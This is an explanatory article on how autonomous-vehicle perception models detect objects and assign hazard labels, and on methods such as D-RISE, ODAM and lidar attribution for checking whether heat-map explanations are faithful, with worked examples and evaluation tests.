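# Explaining hazard labels in autonomous-vehicle perception: why a model flags an object, and how people can check the reason

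## What is a hazard label, and what would count as the reason for it?

A self-driving car finds the objects around it with machine-learning models that process camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser range) measurements. Many cars with driver assistance do the same on a smaller scale. Most of these objects, such as parked cars, lamp posts and people on the far pavement, need no response. A hazard label is the judgement that a particular object or event calls for a response from the driver or the car. The models consist of millions of learned numbers rather than readable rules, so the label usually comes without a reason, and researchers have been working on ways to supply one.

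The "reason" for a hazard label can mean several things, because the label comes late in a chain of computations and each step's output has its own explanation. Tracing one pedestrian through the whole chain helps make this clear.

### One pedestrian, from the camera to the brakes

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 84 publications, divides a conventional driving system into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead.

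Perception starts with the detector, the model that finds objects in the sensor data. For the pedestrian, it outputs a box (a rectangle around her in the image), a class ("person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps a box scored 0.62. If heavy rain lowers the score to 0.41, the system discards the box, and later stages have no record of the pedestrian unless another sensor detects her. The score is not necessarily the probability that the box contains a person. Of a hundred "person" boxes scored 0.62, fifty might contain one, or ninety. The score also doesn't show which pixels raised or lowered it, so it doesn't explain the detection.

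To find out whether a box is in the right place, developers compare it with one that a person has drawn, using a measure called intersection-over-union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

If a hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detector's box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the two overlap by 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the total area covered, is 0.6. If the detector's box is 20 pixels off instead, the IoU falls to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.33. Many tests count a detection as correct when the IoU is at least 0.5, so only the first box would pass. The software also uses IoU to remove duplicates, since a detector tends to propose several overlapping boxes for one person and only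 the one with the highest score is kept.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one object, which provides a record of the pedestrian's past positions and an estimate of her speed. A prediction step extrapolates her path over the next few seconds. Around this point, the system determines whether she is a hazard, either through an explicit label or through a penalty that the planner assigns to paths that pass too close to her. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control software turns them into steering and braking.

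The weakness of such a chain is that errors pass from one stage to the next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of newer designs, describes how later stages amplify noise from perception. But the chain helps with explanation because each stage leaves an output that people can inspect. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that this makes the source of an error easier to trace.

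### When one model does several of the steps

Many recent systems merge the steps. The earlier kind maps camera images directly to a path or control commands. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), one fault of these models is that, without language, they offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Vision-language-action models, which take in images and output a path for the car, are meant to fix this because they can also produce text. Waymo's EMMA, which *ExploreVLA* (2026) classifies as a unified design, performs detection and planning in a single model. Hu and colleagues also describe dual systems, in which a large vision-language model reasons slowly and a separate, faster planner drives.

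NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is an example of the unified kind. It receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a reasoning trace (a short text that links a driving decision to its causes), and then produces a path covering about six seconds. For example, it might write that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is entering the lane. The model need not output a box around her, a confidence score, or a separate hazard label. The only sign that she affected the decision may be that sentence, or a path that slows down. An engineer can still ask the same questions as at each stage of the older chain, but there is often no intermediate output that would answer them.

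### Finding an object and judging it dangerous

Detection and danger are different matters, and a little arithmetic separates them. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops after a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Setting that distance equal to the gap *d* and solving for *a* gives the required deceleration, the least braking that stops the car in time:

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) must brake firmly, at 13.9² ÷ (2 × 30) or about 3.2 m/s², to stop before reaching a pedestrian in its lane 30 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the car needs an emergency stop at 6.4 m/s². At 30 km/h and the original distance, it needs only 1.2 m/s². This calculation assumes the brakes act immediately. If the system takes half a second to apply them, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres first, and the braking needed to stop within the original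 30 metres rises from 3.2 to about 4.2 m/s².

If the same pedestrian is on the pavement, still 30 metres ahead, the required deceleration is zero because she is outside the car's path. But the detector still outputs the same class and a similar score, with the box shifted sideways. This output does not indicate whether the car must brake for her or can pass.

Even a hazard label of zero depends on a forecast of what the pedestrian will do. The car covers the 30 metres in a little over two seconds, and in that time someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers three metres, enough to step off a kerb and into the lane. From the same pixels, a system assigns no hazard if it predicts that she will stay put and a serious hazard if it predicts that she will cross. Much of the disagreement between people and models about danger comes from such differences in prediction.

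*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in vision-language-action models, draws a similar distinction in its instructions. Objects are "dormant" if they are visible but not currently affecting the driving, and "active causal" if they are influencing the decision now. This distinction is close to the one between non-hazards and hazards, but it doesn't match exactly, because a child playing beside the road may be dormant now and still deserve a hazard label.

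### Where hazard labels come from

Some hazard labels come from a written rule. For example, a system might flag any object whose required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². Our pedestrian in the lane would be flagged at 3.2 m/s², and the reason for the label would be that calculation. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but any errors the detector and tracker made in the distance and speed would also affect the repeated result. Some rules are much cruder, as contest entries described below show.

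Other labels come from models that learn from human annotations. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA had people mark the objects that influenced the car's behaviour in recorded drives, and the causes of each manoeuvre. For the reasoning data, annotators first record only the factors in the scene that directly influence the driving decision. They then label the decision itself, choosing at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list ("yield", for instance). They may use only evidence from before the decision. Earlier datasets often let annotators watch the whole clip, so they could cite something that happened after the driver braked as the cause. Many of these datasets also contained vague advice to be cautious that wasn't tied to any action. The newer procedure fixes both faults, but annotators working from a recording still have to infer the driver's reason, so a model trained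 on their labels learns what they considered relevant.

The newest source of hazard labels is a general vision-language model that receives an image and a request to describe the dangers. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for one such system. What counts as a hazard in this system depends heavily on the wording of those prompts and on a size limit. The model lists the hazards in each of 25 frames from a ten-second clip, using a prompt that gives an animal, a person, debris or "anything that is blocking the road" as possible hazards. A language model ranks the items by danger and checks them against a separate list of objects in the video. CLIP, an image-text matching model, then matches the items to boxes in the image. The published prompt includes neither the car's speed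 nor any distance, so a person on the pavement fits its definition about as well as a person in the lane. The matching step also ignores any image crop under 175 pixels wide or high, which rules out most hazards while they are still far away.

### How the COOOL contests made and scored hazard labels

Researchers needed shared test data, particularly for objects that no training set lists. *COOOL* (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) supplied 200 annotated dashcam clips with kangaroos, wild boars, drifting smoke and plastic bags alongside the usual cars and pedestrians. Undergraduates and local high-school students drew and labelled the boxes around objects under expert supervision. The contest gave entrants the boxes and asked them to identify when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous, and what each hazard was.

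A driver's reaction is useful evidence because it is something a person did, rather than an opinion given afterwards. It shows that something mattered to the driver, but not which hazard it was. AlShami and colleagues counted between one and 18 potential hazards in view at the moment of reaction, most often three.

The organisers scored hazard identification by dividing the number of correct picks by the number of true hazards or the number of guesses, whichever was larger, so that an entry could not win by flagging everything. Their baseline chose the box nearest the centre of the image. *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, by the runners-up Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), reports a score of 0.221 for that baseline on the contest's main test set. The runners-up scored 0.535 by flagging every object whose predicted class was missing from a short list of ordinary traffic,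 and 0.570 when they also dropped objects that barely moved across the image. Their list of safe classes included "tank" and "cloud", because the classifier tended to give those names to small or dark vehicles. It did not include "man" or "woman", so the class rule alone treated pedestrians as hazards wherever they stood.

*Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (Duong and Gomez-Krämer, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined several such rules by vote. An object gained votes for clues such as lying near the image centre, moving in a different direction from the car, or appearing around the time the driver reacted. These clues are sensible, but none of them measures whether the car can stop.

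The captions fared worst. A caption counted as right if it contained the annotated class name and as wrong otherwise, and according to Duong and Gomez-Krämer the scoring program considered only the first 35 characters. They filled that space with high-scoring words, doubling the weight of nouns and doubling it again for things that do not belong on a street. They acknowledged that the result could be harder for people to read, and kept the readable version as their general method. Picek and colleagues faced the same incentive. Shown a bush in the road, their model wrote "Large bush obstructs road ahead", but when asked for likely class names it returned "Vehicle bush animal obstacle hazard". Any driver would prefer the sentence, yet on the main test set word lists scored 0.162 and sentences 0.069.

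The second edition, *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), asked instead for a short report describing each hazard or accident and explaining why it was dangerous. It combined the original clips with two other collections, about 700 videos in all. Four human teams wrote reference captions, and people checked additional captions generated by vision-language models. Automatic scores measured how much a report's wording and content overlapped with the references. The organisers considered these scores insufficient on their own and planned to have human judges rank the top reports.

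*Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi, 2025) describes a system that took second place on the open leaderboard, where the best average score was only 0.152. When three people compared candidate reports without knowing which settings had produced them, two sets tied despite having different automatic scores. Some reports confused left with right, a one-word error that barely changes an overlap score but may matter most to someone reconstructing a collision.

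A successor, *AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026), replaced free text entirely with fixed-answer questions about more than 600 clips, including who was at fault and what could have prevented the incident. The best team averaged 0.658, and many entries scored near 0.40. Fixed answers are much harder to game than captions. But every question counts equally, so recognising rain adds as much to a model's score as identifying the cause.

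All three contests compare a system's output with what people wrote or marked. They can show that a description fits the scene, but they don't test whether it is related to how the system picked out the object.

### Three different "why" questions

Return to the pedestrian and suppose the car brakes. Somebody asks why.

They may be asking why the system detected her. The answer would be the regions or features of the image that raised the box's score above the threshold. Perhaps her legs and upright outline contributed most, or the zebra crossing under her feet did, which would be worrying. A good answer identifies something whose removal would weaken the detection.

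They may instead be asking why the system judged her a hazard. The answer then concerns her position, her distance, the car's speed and her predicted movement. Moving her to the pavement and keeping her there should remove the hazard label but barely change the detection.

People may also want to know why the car braked. The person the model flagged may not have been the reason. If there was a red light just beyond her, the planner might have braked the same way on an empty road. Even if the detection and the hazard label are both correct, we still need to know what would have changed the car's planned path.

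A heat map is an image overlay that scores how much each region contributed to a detection. It addresses only the detection, but a viewer who sees a pedestrian's body highlighted can easily take it to show that the car braked for her. Kuznietsov and colleagues urge care even when using such explanations to understand the detection, since one can often alter features that an explanation ranks as important without changing the output.

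### True to the model, or convincing to a person

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the model's output. It is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, as the COOOL baseline shows. The baseline picks the box nearest the image centre, and a separate captioning model then describes the cropped picture. If the crop shows a kangaroo and the caption correctly names it, most people would accept a kangaroo in the road as the reason for the alarm. That explanation is plausible but not faithful, because the animal's species played no part in the choice. The faithful explanation is that the box was closest to the image centre. A driver would find this absurd, but an engineer could use it to see what needs fixing.

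Kuznietsov and colleagues make a related distinction between explainable systems and justifiable decisions. They call a system explainable if it gives an explanation with its output, but warn that the explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind the output. They call a decision justifiable if one can show why it was good, as "there was a kangaroo" does for the alarm, without showing how the system computed it.

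A second distinction is whether an explanation is added afterwards or built in. Explanations *added afterwards* (post hoc) come from a separate procedure that runs after the model has produced its output. These procedures typically need only the model, its input and its output, so they work on almost any system but can miss what happened inside it. *Built-in* (ante hoc) explanations come directly from quantities the system uses to reach its decision. In the required-deceleration rule, for example, the number that triggers the label is also the explanation.

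Kuznietsov and colleagues rate built-in explanations as generally more trustworthy and easier to verify, but being built in does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or complete. A built-in rule explains the hazard label but not the detector whose output it uses. A system can also produce an explanation that does not determine its decision. Alpamayo, for example, writes a reasoning trace before it produces a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the path generator as using the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images and the car's motion as well as the written words. The path could therefore depend on something that the trace leaves out, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

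### Who is asking

An engineer looking for a fault most needs an explanation that is faithful to how the model produced its output. She can spend an afternoon on one missed pedestrian, accept a messy or technical explanation, and repeat the analysis over thousands of clips to see whether the detector relies on zebra crossings to detect pedestrians. A plausible but wrong explanation harms her work because she will repair the wrong component.

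The safety driver, the trained person who supervises a test vehicle and can take over, has about two seconds in the example above, while the car covers 30 metres. In that time, the driver needs to know whether the system has detected the pedestrian and will brake. An explanation that takes longer to read is useless at that moment, even if it is accurate. AlShami and colleagues raised a harder case in *2COOOL*, asking how a car that slows for an "unrecognized object" should explain this to a safety driver or a passenger when the system has no name for the object.

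A passenger usually cannot intervene and mostly wants to know whether the sudden braking was reasonable. Passengers are therefore the easiest audience to satisfy with an explanation that is only plausible. Kuznietsov and colleagues want explanations to help users match their trust to what the vehicle can do, but a fluent, unfaithful explanation can make that match worse.

An investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events from records, as happened after a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The investigator needs the boxes, classes, scores, tracks and planned paths as they stood at the time, along with the exact version of the software. If a developer runs an explanation method on an updated model months later, the result will explain the updated model rather than the one in use at the time.

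## Which parts of the image produced a detection?

An engineer who wants to know why the detector put a box around the pedestrian would usually start with a heat map, provided she has saved the camera frame and the version of the model that was running. Researchers first developed heat maps for image classifiers, which label a whole picture, and had to rework them for detectors. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) counted 1,070 Google Scholar results on explainable AI and object detection for 2022 and 3,680 for 2024, but still describe research on explaining detectors as scarce.

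### Why a classifier's heat map is not enough

A classifier outputs one set of class scores for the entire image, so to explain the label "person", a method only has to find the regions that raised the "person" score. But if the frame shows five pedestrians and an engineer is asking about the one in the lane, a map of those regions may highlight all five. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining classifiers, to the YOLOv3 detector, and the maps highlighted every object of a similar category.

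The location of the box needs an explanation too. In one example, an umbrella handle caused a detector to draw too large a box. In a car, such an error can matter as much as a wrong class. If the system estimates distance from the point where the box meets the road, a misplaced lower edge makes a pedestrian seem nearer or farther away than she is.

Altering an image also shifts the detector's overlapping proposed boxes, so a method that relies on such changes needs a rule for deciding which new box to compare with the original one.

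### D-RISE: hide parts of the image and run the detector again

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. To explain the box around our pedestrian, it goes through four steps:

1. Make the masks. D-RISE lays a coarse grid over the image, typically 16 by 16 cells, and keeps each cell with probability *p* (usually 0.5). It then enlarges the mask smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The standard setting is *N* = 5,000 masks.
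2. Run the detector on every masked image and collect all the boxes it proposes.
3. For each masked image, find the proposal that best matches the original detection. The match score is IoU × class similarity × objectness. Class similarity compares the two sets of class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's score for the box containing any object at all. (Some detectors don't output objectness, in which case D-RISE drops it.)
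4. Average the masks, giving more weight to those with a high match score.

A proposal with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 gets a match score of about 0.50. Because the factors multiply, one low value makes the whole score low. For example, a well-placed box with the wrong class scores low, and so does a confident "person" detection on the other side of the street.

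The last step, written as a formula, gives the heat map *S*:

*S* = (1/*Np*) Σ *f*(masked image) · *M*

*M* is a mask, with 1 for visible cells and 0 for hidden ones, *f* is the match score, and the sum runs over all the masks. *Np* is the expected number of masks in which a given cell is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues do not divide by *Np*, which changes the scale of the map but not the order of the regions.

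A small example shows what the average does. Divide a crop around the pedestrian into four cells (head, torso, legs and road) and use all six masks that show exactly two of them:

| Visible cells | Match score |
|---|---|
| Head + torso | 0.7 |
| Head + legs | 0.5 |
| Torso + legs | 0.6 |
| Torso + road | 0.6 |
| Legs + road | 0.1 |
| Head + road | 0.3 |

With six masks and half the cells visible, *Np* is 3. The torso appears in three masks, so its score is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the head, 0.40 for the legs and 0.33 for the road.

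The road's score of 0.33 seems high for a patch of tarmac, but every mask that shows the road also shows part of the pedestrian. If we assume instead that each cell adds a fixed amount to the match score, the best-fitting amounts are 0.48 for the torso, 0.28 for the head, 0.13 for the legs and 0.03 for the road. The order is the same, but the road's contribution is close to zero. A D-RISE map is therefore safer to read as a ranking of cells than as a measure of each cell's share of the match score.

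Averaging to a single number per cell also hides how a cell's effect depends on which other cells are visible. When the torso is visible, the score is 0.6 whether the legs or the road is added, so the legs seem useless. When only the head is visible, adding the legs raises the score to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the road. In this example, the legs help only when the torso is hidden, as it might be behind a parked car.

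D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed an object. The engineer draws a box around the missed pedestrian and uses it as the target. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They take such a result to mean that the detector picked up useful features but probably lost the object in later processing. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features.

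### Using gradients: Grad-CAM, ODAM and EigenCAM

Running a detector thousands of times is slow. An engineer with access to the network's internals can instead get a map from one forward pass and one backward pass.

Each layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids of values, called activations, that are high wherever a learned pattern occurs in the image. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one activation changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps. Because averaging discards where the gradients were large, Grad-CAM is unsuitable for explaining the detection of a single object.

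Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 on each of two pedestrians, A and B, and the gradient of the score for A's box is 0.4 at A and 0 at B. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.2 and multiplies each activation by that average, so both pedestrians get 0.4, even though B had no effect on A's box.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keep a separate weight for each position. In the same example, A gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and B gets 0. Their full formula is:

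*H* = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂*Y*/∂*A*ₖ) ∘ *A*ₖ )

*Y* is the output to explain, *A*ₖ is the *k*-th feature map, and ∂*Y*/∂*A*ₖ is its grid of gradients. Φ blurs the gradients a little because they tend to be noisy, ∘ multiplies the two grids cell by cell, and ReLU sets negative values to zero so only regions that support the output remain. *Y* can be the class score or any coordinate of the box, so an engineer can make one map for "person" and another for the box's left edge.

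In crowds, ODAM's maps can still highlight neighbouring people. Zhao and Chan also propose training the detector to keep the maps of different objects apart, and using the maps to decide whether two overlapping boxes show one person or two. This training may improve the detector, but it also changes it, so the new maps can't explain a decision made by the original detector.

EigenCAM uses no gradients. It takes the feature maps of one layer, finds the single combination that accounts for the most variation (the first principal component), and shows where that combination is strong. It does not target a particular detection, so it gives the same map for the pedestrian, the van beside her and a false alarm on a litter bin. The map can still look convincing, because strong activations often fall on prominent objects. This makes EigenCAM a good baseline. If another method's map of the pedestrian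 looks much like EigenCAM's, it probably shows little that is specific to her box.

### Searching for the regions that matter

Random masks tend to produce speckled maps, and gradients work poorly on some newer detectors that combine images with text. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of method on Grounding DINO, which finds whatever a text prompt names. ODAM, the gradient-based method, produced diffuse maps, which they attributed to the gradients mixing the influence of the text with that of the image.

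Their alternative divides the image into about 100 irregular regions that follow its colours and edges. It then ranks the regions by adding them to a set *S* one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases this score:

*F*(*S*) = match with only *S* visible + (1 − match with *S* hidden)

The match is again the IoU with the target box multiplied by the confidence score for its class. The first part is high when the chosen regions are enough to produce the detection, and the second is high when the detection fails without them.

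The four-cell example shows why both terms of *F* help. Torso + legs and torso + road each gave a match of 0.6. Hiding torso + legs leaves head + road, which gives a match of 0.3, so *F* is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Hiding torso + road leaves head + legs, which gives 0.5, so *F* is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The best pair is head + torso, with an *F* of 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6.

With 100 regions, this search takes 10,100 runs of the detector. There are 100 candidates for the first place, 99 for the second and so on, which makes 5,050 trials. Each trial runs the detector twice, once with the regions visible and once with them hidden. The search also has to start again for each object, whereas D-RISE uses the same 5,000 runs for every object in the image.

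*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method, PhaseWin, that cuts the number of runs to about 2,850 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. PhaseWin scores all the remaining regions, accepts the best one, and discards those whose gain is below a fixed fraction of the best. It then examines the most promising candidates in small groups and leaves the doubtful ones for the next round. According to the abstract, PhaseWin keeps over 95% of the original quality with about 20% of the computation. In the paper's results on COCO with 100 regions, the figures are 94% on the main faithfulness measure and 28% of the runs, which is still a large saving.

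*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the 2025 work, showed that a mathematical guarantee does not apply to the search. Under the guarantee, picking the best region at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. It holds for scores that never fall as regions are added and that have diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already visible. Chen and colleagues had argued that their score has diminishing returns.

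The four cells show why. If the torso is the first cell added to *S*, its gain has two parts: how much the torso alone raises the score above that of a blank image, and how much the full image's score drops without the torso. If the torso is added last, its gain has the same two parts, so its gain is always the same whether it is added first or last. If gains never rise as cells are added, they can't fall either, so every region would have to contribute a fixed amount whatever else was visible. Neither real detectors nor the scores in the example behave that way. The search can still work well in practice, but its success needs another explanation. The 2026 version of PhaseWin offers one based on different assumptions.

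*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) questions whether a full ranking is needed. Its method, TRACE, searches for the best fixed-size set of regions and orders them only when a test requires it. This suits an engineer who wants to know which few regions were enough to detect the pedestrian and doesn't need the order of the other ninety.

### Which methods could run in a car?

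The methods differ most in the access they need and in how long they take:

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost | Separate map for each object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Images in, boxes and scores out | 5,000 runs per image; 70 to 170 seconds | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | One pass forward and one back | No |
| ODAM | Activations and gradients | 2 milliseconds per object | Yes |
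| EigenCAM | Activations | One pass forward and a short calculation | No |
| Visual Precision Search | Images in, all candidate boxes and scores out | 10,100 runs per object | Yes |
| PhaseWin | Images in, all candidate boxes and scores out | 2,850 runs per object | Yes |

D-RISE needs 70 seconds for its faster detector, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost a kilometre in that time. D-RISE and the search methods are therefore too slow to use while driving, but engineers and investigators can use them on saved frames. They also suit an outside investigator who can run a manufacturer's model but cannot inspect its internals.

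ODAM is fast enough to be a candidate, since the car moves only about 3 centimetres in the 2 milliseconds it takes to map one object. But mapping 20 objects one after another would take 40 milliseconds, longer than the gap between frames of a camera that records 30 per second, so a car might produce maps only for objects with a hazard label. Zhao and Chan also ran their experiments on a powerful desktop graphics card. The computer in a car has other work to do, and manufacturers often remove the software for computing gradients from the version they install. *Explainable AI for object detection from autonomous vehicles* (Hogan, 2025), a doctoral thesis, adapted Grad-CAM to the YOLOv5 detector and evaluated its real-time performance. The resulting maps cover the class score, the objectness score and the box coordinates.

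### Evidence from outside the box

Heat maps have repeatedly shown that detectors also use pixels outside the boxes they draw. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used the tap above a sink to find the sink, although the annotators had not counted taps as part of sinks. Detectors also used ski poles to find skis. In one picture, a detector labelled a television as a microwave, and the heat map showed that the error came from the objects around the television.

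These cases came from ordinary photographs, and nobody knew in advance what the right explanation was. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore also trained a detector on images in which they had put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot elsewhere in a test image, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. The biased detector was also about 11% less accurate on hydrants in unaltered images. A driving dataset could contain a similar cue by accident. If most of its pedestrians stand on zebra crossings, a detector may come to depend on the stripes and do worse on people who cross elsewhere.

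Chen and colleagues studied the opposite problem, surroundings that prevent a correct detection. They took COCO objects that Grounding DINO had placed correctly but misclassified, and searched for a set of regions that would produce the right answer. Hiding enough of the rest of the image corrected the error in 70% of cases. It also produced a correct detection for 41% of objects the detector had missed altogether. These results are good evidence that the surroundings contributed to many of the errors, but weaker evidence about any particular hidden region, because the search was given the correct box and class as its target and could try thousands of combinations.

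Using context is sometimes reasonable. People do it too, and a bicycle wheel sticking out from behind a van is a good reason to expect a cyclist. A heat map can show that a detector depends on context, but an engineer has to judge whether the same context will be present on other roads.

### Lidar detectors

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, dense near the car and sparse far away. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapts D-RISE to lidar. The method, OccAM, groups the points into 20-centimetre cubes and removes whole cubes at random. It removes a larger share of the nearby cubes because close objects have so many points that the detector would otherwise find them every time. The 3,000 runs take about 50 seconds per scan and give each point a score for each detected object.

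For pedestrians and cyclists, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most. For cars, the PointPillars detector depended heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly. It mistook a trailer for a car, apparently because of the plate. PointPillars even detected some cars in boxes that contained no lidar points. For these, the maps highlighted gaps in the surrounding ground, like the shadow a car leaves by blocking the laser.

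*FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) breaks a detector's internal 3D features into 64 recurring patterns, finds the points where many patterns are active, and uses gradients to pick out the points that affect one object. Its explanations are less noisy than OccAM's, and it can explain each dimension of a box separately. In the paper's tests, a detector called SECOND estimated most properties of a car from its four corners but estimated its height from points on the top.

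More recently, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) adapted integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. When averaged over many scenes, the resulting maps tend to highlight the left corner of a car for PointPillars and an L-shaped area for SECOND.

These results agree only in part. For PointPillars, OccAM emphasises licence plates and the 2026 method emphasises a corner. For SECOND, Schinagl and colleagues found the roof important for recognising a car, while Liu and colleagues found that the corners dominated everything except height. Some of the difference may come from using separately trained copies of the detectors. The methods also measure different things, since some test the effect of removing a group of points and others the effect of changing a feature slightly. An engineer who used only one method could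 easily reach too simple an explanation.

### Detectors that combine several sensors

Many cars combine camera, radar and lidar data in one network, which makes it hard to tell which sensor a detection came from. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first method for dividing a driving model's output among its sensors. The method runs the network once on all the data and records how each unit responded. It then freezes those responses, which turns the network into a chain of simple additions and multiplications, and sends each sensor's data through separately. The resulting parts, plus a remainder that belongs to no sensor, add up to the original output.

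Because the method freezes the responses, a unit's shares may not show that one sensor cancelled another's evidence. For example, a unit might pass on positive totals and block negative ones. If the camera contributes +3 and the radar −1, the unit passes on the total of 2 and the method records 3 and −1. If the camera contributes +1 and the radar −3, the unit blocks the total of −2 and the method records zero for both, even though the radar cancelled the camera's evidence. That would matter to someone asking why a car with a working camera missed a pedestrian.

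Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that explanations taken from inside one such model don't carry over to others. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of about 400,000 objects. In the main dataset, the camera detector alone found 14% of pedestrians, the lidar detector alone found 21%, both found 28%, and neither found 37%. The total includes many distant objects; beyond 50 metres, both detectors missed 58% of objects of all kinds. Small objects such as traffic cones were much more likely than trucks to be found only by the camera detector.

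A map built from this record shows how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car. Adding the map to four existing fusion detectors raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and the detector that already adapted most to its inputs gained the least. Engineers can inspect the map before a car goes on the road, but it describes how two separate detectors usually perform and can't show which sensor was responsible for a particular box in a combined system.

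Engineers can already get a detailed map of one object for lidar-only systems, at least offline. For systems that combine sensors, Park and colleagues can divide the output by sensor. This is less detailed, and so far it is a research result on the public nuScenes driving data.

### What a heat map leaves out

A map shows where the evidence for a detection lay, but the viewer has to infer what the detector responded to there. If the map for our pedestrian highlights her head and shoulders, the detector could have learned a good deal about people, or it could respond to any round shape above a wider one, including a mannequin in a shop window. Schinagl and colleagues concluded that a licence plate had made a trailer look like a car, but their map showed only the location of the evidence. Testing such an inference takes more images, for instance of the same trailer without its plate.

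The map shows even less about danger. Moving the pedestrian from the lane to the pavement barely changes the detection, so it may barely change the map either. An engineer could apply D-RISE to a hazard score by using that score as *f* in the formula. The map might then highlight the kerb or the lane marking next to her, which would be more useful, but it still wouldn't show whether the model predicted that she would step out. Some of the reason may not be in the image, because the required deceleration depends on the car's speed, and the camera frame can be the same at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h.

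## How can one tell whether a heat map is true to the detector?

A heat map that covers our pedestrian's head and shoulders looks right whether or not the detector used them. There is no known correct map to check it against. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, people can mark where an object is, but a model's evidence is internal and may lie elsewhere. Researchers therefore test heat maps indirectly, by comparing the map with a hand-drawn box, altering the image, or scrambling the detector. These tests measure different things, so a map can pass one and fail another.

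### Does the map point at the right object?

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scored pixel in the map lies inside the box that an annotator drew around the object. A method's score is the share of its maps that pass. A variant, the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of the map's total value inside the box, so a map that spreads over the whole street scores low.

When Petsiuk and colleagues played the game with maps for the YOLOv3 detector, D-RISE hit the box 97% of the time and Grad-CAM 52%. These scores are useful because a map that lights up the wrong pedestrian usually doesn't help explain the one in question. But the game measures agreement with the annotator rather than with the detector's reasons. A program that put a bright spot in the centre of every detected box, without examining the detector, would score close to 100% on correct detections.

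A faithful map can also score badly on the pointing game. If Petsiuk and colleagues' hydrant detector responds to a blue dot outside the hydrant's box, a faithful map has to highlight the dot, which counts as a miss. They acknowledge that such measures assume the model doesn't use the object's surroundings.

Gu and colleagues use the pointing game only on correct detections. A false alarm has no annotated box for the heat map's peak to fall inside, so the game is of little use for some of the errors engineers most want to explain.

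### Removing and restoring the highlighted pixels

The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with the highest-scored, and runs the detector again after each step to record how well the result still matches the original detection. Plotting the match against the share of missing pixels gives a curve. If the map is faithful, the match drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so with a faithful map the match rises quickly and the area is large.

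In the four-cell example used for D-RISE, the method ranked the cells in the order torso, head, legs, road. Halfway through the deletion test, only the legs and road remain, and the match is 0.1. Halfway through the insertion test, only the torso and head are visible, and the match is 0.7. A map with the opposite ranking would swap the two figures.

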